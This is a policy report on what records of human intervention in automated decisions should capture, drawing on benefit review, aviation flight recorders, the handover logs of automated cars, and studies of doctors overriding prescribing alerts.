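# Records of human intervention in automated decisions: what regulators should require

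## What a human intervention is and what a record of it can show

Banks, benefit offices, employers and police forces use software to propose decisions about people, and a member of staff often looks at the proposal before or after it takes effect. In this report, a recommendation is the software's output, which may be a score, a label, a proposed decision or a proposed action. The reviewer is the person who can accept, change or stop it. An intervention is any act by the reviewer that changes, sets aside, reverses or stops what the system would have done. An intervention record is the organisation's entry for one reviewed case, even if the reviewer agreed with the recommendation, and the log is the collection of these entries.

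The most basic use of a log is to show whether a person reviewed a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million after finding that software had deactivated driver accounts without human involvement. Uber insisted that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026). Adequate records should settle such disputes quickly, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the reviewer improved the decision.

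### The steps of a reviewed decision

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) draw on English administrative law to treat an automated decision as a process. It runs from commissioning the system, through designing the model and making individual decisions, to the effects of those decisions and any later investigation. An intervention record covers only a middle part of this process, but that part includes several steps.

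Take an invented case. A woman applies for housing benefit, and the benefit office uses a system that checks each claim against tax data.

1. Input: the system receives her application and her tax record, which still shows the salary from a job she lost in March.
2. Recommendation: the system proposes a refusal, with a score of 0.81 for the likelihood that her income exceeds the limit.
3. What the reviewer sees: the screen shows the word "refuse", the score and the two income figures. The letter from her former employer sits in another folder.
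4. The reviewer's action: the reviewer opens the folder, reads the letter and changes the refusal to a grant.
5. Final decision: the office pays the benefit. This can differ from what the reviewer did, for instance if a supervisor restores the refusal.
6. Later outcome: a check the following year confirms that she was entitled to the money, or nobody ever checks.

The recommendation was reasonable given the salary in the data, but that salary was wrong. The reviewer corrected the recommendation only because she looked for something the screen did not show. An entry that reads "refusal changed to grant" records none of this.

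The third step is easy to leave out of a record, but there is evidence that it matters a good deal. In the experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct, using an AI fact-checker whose help was presented in several ways. On the sentences where the model was least confident, some presentations helped most when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall. Showing only the evidence, alongside search results, helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. An auditor who does not know what was on the screen may therefore blame the reviewer for an error caused by how the AI's help was presented.

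The last step has a gap that better record-keeping cannot fill. If the reviewer had accepted the refusal and the woman had not appealed, the office would probably never have learnt of its mistake. Lenders have the same problem, because nobody finds out whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, meaning that outcomes become known for only some decisions.

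### Agreeing, disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers (the bodies that develop an AI system or market it under their own name) to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use them, "disregard, override or reverse" their output, and halt them with a stop button or something similar. The article does not define those three quoted verbs, which in ordinary use describe rather different acts.

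| What the reviewer does | In the housing benefit case | Recommendation and final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Accepts the refusal | Match |
| Disregards | Puts the proposal aside and decides from the file | May match or differ |
| Overrides | Grants the benefit instead | Differ |
| Reverses | Restores a benefit that the system had already cut off | Differ, but the first decision had effect for a while |
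| Stops | Halts all automated refusals until the office repairs the tax data | No final decision yet, perhaps in hundreds of cases |

A log needs to include cases where the reviewer agreed with the recommendation, even though agreement is not an intervention. The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer overrode the recommendation, and nobody can calculate it from a log that holds only disagreements, because the total number of reviewed cases is missing. A reviewer who disregards a recommended refusal, works through the file and reaches the same decision has done what one would hope for, but a comparison of the recommendation with the decision shows only agreement.

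*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts more actions as interventions, including flagging or escalating a case and retraining or redesigning the system. In its example, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient is overseeing the system in real time. A designer who monitors its performance over many patients, and eventually retrains it, is doing what the paper calls systemic oversight. The designer needs the whole log, because a single entry cannot show that a model is slowly getting worse.

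When a person intervenes matters as much as what they do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, concentrates on review before an output takes effect, because a person can still prevent the harm. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts this with sampling, where staff check a selection of decisions already carried out. Sampling is cheaper when there are many decisions, but people may have suffered the consequences by the time anyone checks, and errors outside the sample can go unnoticed.

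Review on appeal also comes late, and it gives an unrepresentative sample because it covers only the decisions that people challenge. People who do not know that software decided their claim, or who lack the time to appeal, never reach the reviewer. If appeal officers overturn 30% of the refusals they see, the share of all refusals that were wrong could still be well above or below 30%. An organisation that reviews only on appeal can truthfully say that people review its decisions, even though most of those decisions took effect without human review. An entry therefore has to show when the review happened and whether the decision was already in force.

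### Rubber-stamping, automation bias and harmful overrides

Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without examining them closely enough to notice errors, so a reviewer who studies a thousand files and agrees with the system every time may still be doing the job well. In its July 2025 guidance, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch data protection authority asks human assessors to consider all the relevant factors, not just those that went into the algorithm.

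Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how rubber-stamping happens. Between 2016 and 2019 it compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because management set targets for the number of notices but not for their accuracy.

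Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that psychologists knew of it from aviation long before modern AI, and that they understand it mainly as a failure of attention. Tiredness, workload, training and screen design seem to contribute. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from an AI. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of how experienced they were.

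A third situation looks the same in a log. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser could see that a category was wrong and still leave it unchanged. Neither a warning about automation bias nor a closer look at the file would have helped. The log would read "accepted" for this adviser, for the hurried Robodebt official, for the radiologist who trusted the machine too much, and for a careful reviewer who agreed with a correct recommendation.

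A high rate of agreement therefore proves little by itself. An external audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats that figure as a reason to ask questions, which seems right. The rate would also be 95% under perfect oversight if the system were correct 95% of the time and officers changed exactly the 5% it got wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same general point about experiments, where people who follow every suggestion from an accurate system score well even though they are merely complying.

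One remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own view before showing the recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts reliance as appropriate only when people start out right and hold firm against wrong advice, or start out wrong and switch to correct advice. If the first opinion matched the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgment. Most ordinary workflows collect no first opinion, so every agreement in them is ambiguous in this way.

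A harmful override replaces a better decision with a worse one. It gets less attention than rubber-stamping, perhaps because it looks like diligence. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases, and simple arithmetic shows how much damage harmful overrides can do.

### The same number of overrides, with opposite results

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight as signal detection, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. On that approach, a review can end in four ways: the reviewer catches an error, misses one, keeps a right answer or changes it to a wrong one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 80 are wrong, and the reviewer overrides 50. Each case has two possible answers, so overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it and overriding a right one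 always makes it wrong. The comparison below covers two reviewers who each make 50 overrides, and the same system with no reviewer.

| | No reviewer | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Errors remaining | 80 | 70 | 110 |
| Catch rate (share of the 80 errors corrected) | 0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

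Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%. Reviewer A removes ten errors on balance, and reviewer B adds thirty. In general, if *c* of the 50 overrides correct an error, the number of errors remaining is

80 − *c* + (50 − *c*) = 130 − 2*c*.

Review therefore reduces errors only if *c* is above 25, meaning more than half of the overrides are right. Depending on *c*, 50 overrides could leave anywhere from 30 to 130 errors.

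Reviewer B can tell good recommendations from bad ones better than chance. Because 8% of the recommendations are wrong, 50 cases picked at random would include about four errors, and B found ten. The office would still have done better without B's review, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 920 to 80, which leaves far more of them to spoil. The more accurate the system, the stronger the reviewer's grounds have to be before an override is likely to improve the decision.

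A regulator who took a low override rate as proof of rubber-stamping, and pressed for more overrides, could easily end up with more reviewers like B. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar risk that providers will design their systems to encourage too much correction, because automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes from research on reliance that a test of how well people catch AI errors must also test whether they leave correct output alone. People can improve at one without clearly improving at the other. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which could be chance. The AI had low confidence on these items, so they were the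 kind on which one would most want a person's judgment.

Other results are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing default judgments, the rulings a court makes when a defendant never responds. With an AI assistant, reviewers accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and the gains from following correct advice outweighed the losses from following bad advice. The study could show this because people also did the same reviews without the assistant, a comparison that a benefit office's log does not contain.

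It does not have the example's number 80 either. The example assumes that somebody knows which recommendations were wrong, and often nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may look at the candidates and judge the result fair, and a court applying discrimination law need not agree with either. They add that the outcome of a legal proceeding can be checked only by another legal proceeding.

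The example also gives every error equal weight. B's work might be worth having if each error B corrected would have left a family without rent money, and each error B introduced led only to a small overpayment by the office. Because B introduces four errors for every one corrected, the harm prevented by each correction would have to be more than four times the harm done by each new error. A log can supply the counts for this judgment, but someone still has to decide how serious each kind of error is.

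### Four purposes of a record

An entry's contents should depend on who will use it and for what purpose. Cobbe and colleagues, following the accountability scholar Mark Bovens, observe that courts, auditors, professional peers and the public need different kinds of account. An intervention record may have to serve four purposes, and data that are enough for one can be useless for another.

Reconstructing a case is the most straightforward task. An investigator needs the first five steps as they stood on the day: the input, the recommendation before anyone changed it, the contents of the screen, who did what and when, and the decision that went out. The investigator also needs to know the version of the system, since a later version might have recommended something else. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes a format for the record of a single decision, whose contents someone can list and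 check, although its cases concern objects such as an image or a registry entry, not benefit claimants.

Giving reasons to the affected person takes less data but more care. The woman who applied for housing benefit needs to know that the office counted a salary she no longer earns and which rule made that salary relevant, because she can dispute both. The explanation can leave out details she has no use for, such as a version number.

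A single entry is not enough to judge the reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that one decision rarely demonstrates automation bias, and they suggest that experts could examine time stamps across decisions for signs of inattention. It would also help to have the reviewer's first opinion and cases where someone has independently established the right answer. The experience of the Polish job centres suggests also recording the reviewer's circumstances, such as the caseload and whether a manager had forbidden overrides. None of this is needed to explain a refusal to a claimant.

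Judging the system requires the original recommendations and the later outcomes, including outcomes in the cases where the reviewer agreed. Counting each override as a system error is unreliable. In the worked example, it gives 50 errors under either reviewer, when the system actually made 80. Under reviewer B, 40 of the 50 overrides would be cases the system had got right, so retraining the system on B's corrections would train it to repeat B's mistakes.

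Records of intervention need to be selective. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead by suggesting that a problem lies in the wrong place. They also warn that indiscriminate recording raises concerns about privacy and surveillance, and that an organisation can obscure important information with too much detail, deliberately or through carelessness. The conflict between recording too little and too much is sharpest when the records cover the reviewers themselves. Timing every click may help an auditor spot rubber-stamping, but it also puts staff under constant observation by their employer.

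## Recorders in aircraft and cars: capturing who was in control

An airliner's flight data recorder documents interventions without anyone having to report them. It samples the pilots' controls and the status of the automation throughout the flight. Investigators can compare the two to find a takeover, even one the crew has forgotten. A log that relies on reviewers to report their own overrides provides no similar way to find the ones they leave out.

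### What a flight data recorder samples

The US rules for large airliners, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* (eCFR), list 91 parameters that a recorder may have to capture. Many describe the flight itself, such as altitude and heading, but others correspond quite closely to the steps of a reviewed decision.

| Step | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Input | Airspeed, altitude, angle of attack |
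| What the automation is doing | Autopilot on or off, flight control modes (including the autothrottle), thrust command |
| What the crew can see or feel | Format of the displays, master warning, stick shaker (a stall warning) |
| What the crew does | Control inputs and the force behind them, rudder pedals, throttle lever position |
| What the aircraft does | Position of the control surfaces, engine thrust, acceleration |

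An autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, moves the throttle levers, so a lever's position alone does not show whether a person moved it. Recording the autothrottle's mode as well can help show this. If the levers move back while the autothrottle is in a mode that should push them forward, a pilot has almost certainly pulled them.

The minimum list is longer for newer aircraft. For airliners built by October 1991, it has 18 or 22 parameters, which include autopilot status but not the autothrottle. It rises to 34 for those built after that date, 57 after August 2000 and 88 after August 2002. Boeing 737s in the last two groups must record four and three more, respectively. Throttle lever position is number 42 on the list, so it is required only on airliners built after August 2000. On a 1995 airliner that recorded only the minimum, investigators would have to use the engines' thrust to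 infer that the levers had been pulled.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, requires flight recorders to log the sideways control position every half second, or every quarter second on the newest group of aircraft (*Pt. 121, App. M*, 2012). If the two pilots can move their controls independently, the recorder must capture both. The recorder runs from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline keeps the data from the last 25 hours of operation.

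Even records this detailed don't show whether a pilot who left the controls alone was monitoring the autopilot closely or had stopped paying attention. Review logs have the same gap, because a careful reviewer and one who approves without checking both leave "accepted" in the log.

### The voice recorder and the move to 25 hours

The cockpit voice recorder fills part of that gap. It records conversation, radio calls, warnings and the clicks of switches. Investigators use these sounds to try to judge the crew's workload, fatigue and awareness of what the aircraft was doing. Until recently, US rules only required it to keep the last two hours.

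That recording time was too short in July 2017, when an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. Their aircraft descended to 100 feet and flew over two others before climbing away. By the time the airline's managers learnt how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders overwrote the audio, and has since counted at least 14 more investigations with the same problem.

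In February 2026, the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the minimum recording time for new aircraft to 25 hours. The rule applies to airline aircraft, and to airliner types with at least 30 seats, built since 16 May 2025. It will also apply to heavier aircraft with fewer seats built from February 2027, and to lighter ones built from February 2029. International standards and European rules have required 25 hours on new large aircraft since 2021.

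The rule does not cover existing aircraft, although a 2024 Act of Congress separately requires airlines to re-equip theirs by May 2030. Cost helps explain the omission. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one on a new aircraft, but the operator of an old aircraft has to buy a whole new unit. The FAA estimated that this would cost $582 million across the existing fleet, before installation. The NTSB and the manufacturer L3Harris objected that the FAA had overcounted the fleet, but it is still cheaper to specify a record before buying the equipment than afterwards.

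The Air Canada case also suggests that records must be kept for longer than people take to discover that they need them. That may be a day after a near miss, but a person refused a benefit might appeal months later.

### What the recorders settled about Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The captain at the controls was still gaining experience on the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high, and the captain selected the autopilot's flight level change mode to bring it down faster. That mode takes an aircraft to the altitude the crew has set, which was 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. They were at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began to climb.

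Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces long passages of the NTSB's reconstruction, which combines flight data with the voice recording. The main events took less than a minute and a half.

| Time | Automation | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | Enters flight level change; the autothrottle starts pushing the levers forward | Nobody calls out the change of mode |
| 11:26:29 | Autopilot goes off | The captain disconnects it |
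| 11:26:33 | Autothrottle changes to "hold" | The captain has pulled the levers back to idle |
| 11:26:43 | The instructor's flight director stays on | The captain's flight director goes off |
| 11:27:23 | Still in "hold" as speed falls below the 132-knot landing reference | Nobody speaks for several seconds |
| 11:27:43 | "Hold" ends about two seconds later | The instructor calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
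| 11:27:50 | | The aircraft hits the seawall |

In "hold" the autothrottle neither moves the levers nor controls the speed, so the engines stayed at idle for about 70 seconds while the crew assumed that the automation was maintaining their speed. The data show that the autothrottle worked as designed and that the captain intervened within seconds of an unexpected climb. His intervention stopped the climb but also switched off the automatic speed control he was relying on.

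The recorders also provided a check on the pilots' memories. The captain could not remember whether he had selected flight level change. Both pilots told investigators that they had followed Asiana's informal practice of turning off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turning the instructor's back on. Data from a quick access recorder, which airlines use for routine analysis, showed that the instructor's flight director had stayed on throughout. The discrepancy mattered because with both off at once, the autothrottle would have resumed control and held the approach speed of 137 knots. The data did support the instructor's memory of seeing 120 knots at about 200 feet.

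### What they could not settle

The flight data show "hold" but not what the captain thought it meant. He said in interviews that he had believed the autothrottle would take over again once he let go of the levers, and that it would always protect a minimum speed. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) calls this a "faulty mental model" of the automation. The same data would fit a pilot who understood "hold" but forgot to watch the speed. That pilot would need better monitoring habits more than a better explanation of the autothrottle.

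To find out whether others shared his misunderstanding, investigators described a similar sequence of actions to several Asiana instructors. One wrongly predicted that the autothrottle would stay in its speed mode, another did not know, and two correctly said that it would go to "hold". An NTSB investigator recounts in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) that a ground instructor had warned students, including the captain, about this quirk. The instructor wanted a clearer warning in Boeing's manual, but the airline did not raise the matter with Boeing. The NTSB included the crew's errors in its statement of probable cause. It named the system's complexity and inadequate descriptions of it by Boeing and Asiana as contributing factors, and the evidence for these could not have come from an onboard recorder.

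The interviews also revealed that the captain feared he would fail his training flight if the runway's guidance lights showed that he was far too low. Each pilot thought it was the other's job to abandon the landing. The recorded flight parameters do not show these beliefs, and the silence on the voice recording has several possible explanations. Gregor (2013) presents the NTSB's transcript in *Group Chairman’s Factual Report* and warns against drawing conclusions from the transcript alone.

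Testimony also has weaknesses, as the mistake about the flight directors shows. Asiana 214 strongly supports collecting both kinds of evidence and questioning people soon, while they still remember. Investigators had an unusual advantage in that case because all the pilots survived. An organisation looking into an odd override in an office can normally question the reviewer too, but it has to notice the override first.

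### Protections for recorded crews, and the case against them

Airlines and pilots have to carry recorders, so recordings would exist even without the protections. The protections more strongly affect how freely crews talk in front of the microphone and whether they volunteer information that no recorder can capture.

Federal law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio to the public. It publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, although a court may order further disclosure under restrictions. The FAA's own regulations prohibit it from using a voice recording to fine a pilot or take action against a licence.

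Confidential reporting covers events that would otherwise leave little trace. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report incidents, and NASA removes the names before adding the reports to its database. If a person reports an unintentional violation within ten days and meets certain other conditions, the FAA waives the penalty. The arrangement does not cover accidents or crimes. A pilot who misunderstood "hold" but recovered in time could report the misunderstanding, which the flight data from a safe landing would not reveal.

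Airlines also check data from ordinary flights for problems such as approaches that were too fast or too steep. If the FAA has approved such a programme, it does not use the data to punish the airline or its staff except for criminal or deliberate acts. At many US airlines, an agreement with the pilots' union allows only a designated gatekeeper to find out who was flying.

Pilots' unions do not think these protections go far enough. The FAA received 37 comments on the 25-hour rule's effect on privacy. Some commenters warned that crews would censor themselves, which could make flying more dangerous, and others feared discipline over conversations from earlier, unrelated flights. The Independent Pilots Association wrote that some countries use recordings to prosecute crews. The FAA replied that it knew of no case in which it had misused a recording, and that the safety benefit outweighed the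 privacy concern. It offered no evidence on whether crews would talk less. It also acknowledged that it has no authority over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back, so the legal protection is weakest against the employer, whom many employees would worry about most.

The protections arguably go too far. Bereaved families may reasonably want to hear evidence that the NTSB can hear. Waiving penalties could shelter careless people along with honest ones, although the exceptions for deliberate acts and crimes limit this. Voluntary reports are also a poor basis for statistics, because a rise may reflect more incidents or just more willingness to report them. The case for access is stronger outside aviation, because a claimant who has been refused may need the reviewer's record to contest the decision. This complicates giving office staff similar protection.

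### Cars: an entry for each handover

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and hand control back to the driver when necessary. The driver can override the system at any time. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car stops itself. The regulation requires a separate memory, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, to record these changes of control.

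Unlike a flight data recorder, this memory does not sample continuously. It makes an entry when one of a set list of events occurs:

- The driver activates the system.
- The system deactivates, with the reason: the driver may have used the off switch, steered, braked or accelerated.
- The system asks the driver to take over, with the reason, such as a planned motorway exit, an unexpected event, a failure or an absent driver.
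- The car starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or starts the manoeuvre that brings it to a stop.
- The car detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry has a date and a time to the second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use. Suppose that a car requests a takeover at 14:02:10, the driver steers at 14:02:16 and the car hits a barrier at 14:02:17. The driver was formally in control at impact, but only for the last second, so an entry of "driver in control at time of collision" would be accurate but misleading. With the times of the request and the override, investigators can consider whether the driver had a fair chance to avoid the crash.

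The store can show that control changed because someone turned the wheel, but not what the driver could see or whether steering was sensible. A record is also of little use if investigators cannot retrieve it. Britain's approval body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, asks manufacturers how to download the data and how long the car keeps them (*Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*). In May 2025 a UN working group was still defining the data requirements for a broader regulation on automated driving (Chen and Hynd, 2025, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*).

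### California's disengagement reports

California used takeovers for a different purpose, to measure how well self-driving cars performed in testing. Companies had to report every disengagement, meaning each time the car left autonomous mode, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. Journalists and companies often turned the reports into rankings by miles per disengagement.

A hypothetical comparison shows the problem with this. Company A tests in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They take over 100 times in 100,000 miles, and five of those takeovers prevent a collision. Company B tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait. They take over 20 times in the same distance, and ten of those takeovers prevent a collision. Company A's disengagement rate is five times as high, but company B's drivers had to prevent twice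 as many collisions, and on easier roads. Publishing the count also gives companies a reason to discourage precautionary takeovers by drivers whose job is to prevent crashes.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has now abandoned the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports gave no "meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary interventions. Under rules approved on 28 April 2026, a company testing with a driver reports a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the rules also add reports on hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled,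 and expand collision reporting. Some provisions took effect at once and the DMV is phasing in the rest.

Several of these measures are clear improvements. A car can detect hard braking without human judgment, and total mileage makes it possible to calculate a rate. The narrower definition of a reportable takeover is more doubtful. Industry commenters asked for it, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine events, and it requires someone to decide what the driver was responding to. If the software misjudges a cyclist's path while every component works normally, and the driver brakes in time, one company might report a failure to drive reliably, while another might say that nothing malfunctioned. Such a case was hard to find among the hundreds of trivial ones in the old reports, but the new reports could omit it. To check a company's classification, the DMV would need the vehicle's data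 from the seconds before the takeover and the driver's explanation for braking.

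## Hospital alerts and medical devices: capturing the reason for an override

When prescribing software warns against a drug that a doctor has ordered, many hospital systems require the doctor to give a reason before the order goes through. Researchers have studied logs of these overrides for over twenty years, often checking the patients' notes to judge whether the doctor was right. Probably no other field has examined its override logs so thoroughly.

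### How an alert fires and how a doctor overrides it

Suppose a doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient whose medication list includes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Taken together, the two drugs can cause serious muscle damage.

1. The software compares the order with the patient's listed drugs, allergies and test results.
2. It finds the pair in a table of known interactions, which also gives the severity.
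3. If the severity is above the hospital's threshold, a window interrupts the doctor and names the danger.
4. The doctor cancels the order, changes it or continues.
5. To continue, the doctor picks a reason from a list, such as "will monitor", or chooses "other" and types one.

The doctor may have a good reason to continue. The patient may have stopped taking simvastatin last month without anyone updating the list, or the doctor may have told the patient to pause it during the course of antibiotics. But a doctor who has already closed 30 such windows that day might also continue without reading the warning, a problem clinicians call alert fatigue.

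The doctor in this example decides before the alert appears, whereas the benefit officer in the housing case saw the recommendation first. The prescription order therefore records the doctor's initial opinion, which most review logs lack. If the doctor cancels the order straight after the warning, the alert very probably changed the decision. However, alert logs contain no entry for a dangerous prescription that the software did not flag, even if a doctor spots the danger unaided.

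### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

Doctors override most alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the early research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found override rates of 49% to 96%. Rates have stayed high. At a Saudi hospital in 2020, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) stood beside prescribers on three cardiology wards and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts. All these alerts followed fixed rules, so we can infer little from these rates about how doctors respond to machine learning predictions.

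To judge whether overrides were sound, researchers usually check a sample of them against the patients' notes, using criteria agreed in advance. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for drug interaction alerts in US primary care between 2009 and 2011. Clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate. The risks in the other 158 included sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined alerts about drugs that can harm people with weak kidneys.

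Nanji and colleagues covered more kinds of alert in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014) and in a 2018 study of hospital inpatients. Wong and colleagues (2018) studied overrides in intensive care in *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit*.

| Study | Alerts | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
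|---|---|---|---|
| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68% (heaviest overriders only) |
| Cho and colleagues | Kidney-related, outpatients | 78% | 28–32% |
| Nanji and colleagues (2014) | Several types, outpatients | 53% | 53% |
| Nanji and colleagues (2018) | Several types, inpatients | 73% | about 60% |
| Wong and colleagues | Several types, intensive care | Studied overrides only | 82% |

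The override rate is a poor guide to the quality of the overrides. Doctors overrode kidney alerts and inpatient alerts at similar rates, but reviewers approved about twice as many of the inpatient overrides. The quality of the overrides seems to depend heavily on the type of alert. In Nanji's inpatient study, reviewers approved 98% of overrides of warnings about duplicate drugs and only 2% of overrides of kidney-related advice.

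Comparing clinicians by their override rates would not have helped much either. Cho and colleagues sampled clinicians who often overrode kidney alerts and clinicians who rarely did. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the first group's overrides appropriate and 31.6% of the second's. Retraining only the heaviest overriders would have reached those responsible for many of the bad overrides, but each of their overrides was almost as likely to be appropriate as one by a colleague.

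The reviewers' verdicts also call for some caution. In the kidney study their agreement was excellent, with a kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They therefore applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too strict. Nanji worked on both outpatient studies, yet her 2014 paper found only 12% of overrides of kidney-related advice appropriate, less than half the share that Cho and colleagues found. Reviewers also depend on the notes, so a doctor who had a good reason but didn't write it down may look careless.

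Wong and colleagues also looked for harm. They found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, as reported in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020). This sixfold difference is good evidence that the reviewers' judgments of which overrides were appropriate reflected a real difference in risk. It doesn't show that accepting the alerts would have prevented all those events, since some of the patients might have come to harm on a different drug.

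The two groups differ less in their number of events than in their rates. Wong's study covered 2,448 overrides, about 2,000 appropriate and 450 inappropriate. Applying the two rates gives roughly 55 events after appropriate overrides and 74 after inappropriate ones. So an auditor who started from the patients who came to harm would have found that experts judged more than two-fifths of the overrides in those cases appropriate.

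### When a high override rate means a bad alert

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions that the software produced between 2019 and 2021. That rate looks less alarming given that pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

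Prescribers overrode 882 of every 1,000 alerts. If the reviewed overrides were typical, pharmacists would have wanted to comment on 28 of those 882. The pharmacists may have missed problems, but the study also found faults in the alerts. The software checked for interactions over too long a period and did not account for patient data, such as heart rhythm measurements, that would have ruled out the danger. One combination of two types of blood thinner triggered almost half of all alerts.

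It was better to fix the alerts than to press those prescribers to override less. Every unnecessary alert they obeyed could have deprived a patient of a useful drug, and time spent on false warnings made the real ones harder to notice. A log can show which alerts to fix first. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* began with the alerts that clinicians at an Arizona hospital had overridden more than 1,000 times in three months. Pharmacists on the team checked the evidence for each interaction, and the researchers wrote new rules that take the patient's circumstances into account.

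The pharmacists' check matters because some frequently overridden alerts are correct. A hospital that switched off every alert with an override rate above 75% would have removed the kidney warnings in Cho's study, even though most of those overrides were mistakes. For this reason, some researchers judge the alert and the response separately, as Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) set out to do in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*. A log that records only the override does not show whether the alert was pointless or vital.

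### What the stated reasons are worth

The reason field ought to help tell these cases apart. In *Structured Override Reasons for Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Electronic Health Records*, Wright and colleagues (2019) compared the lists of reasons at ten US sites. The lists ranged from 3 to 100 options, and some options had nothing to do with drug interactions. In 78% of overrides, the reason given was that the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, that the interaction was not clinically significant, or that the benefit outweighed the risk.

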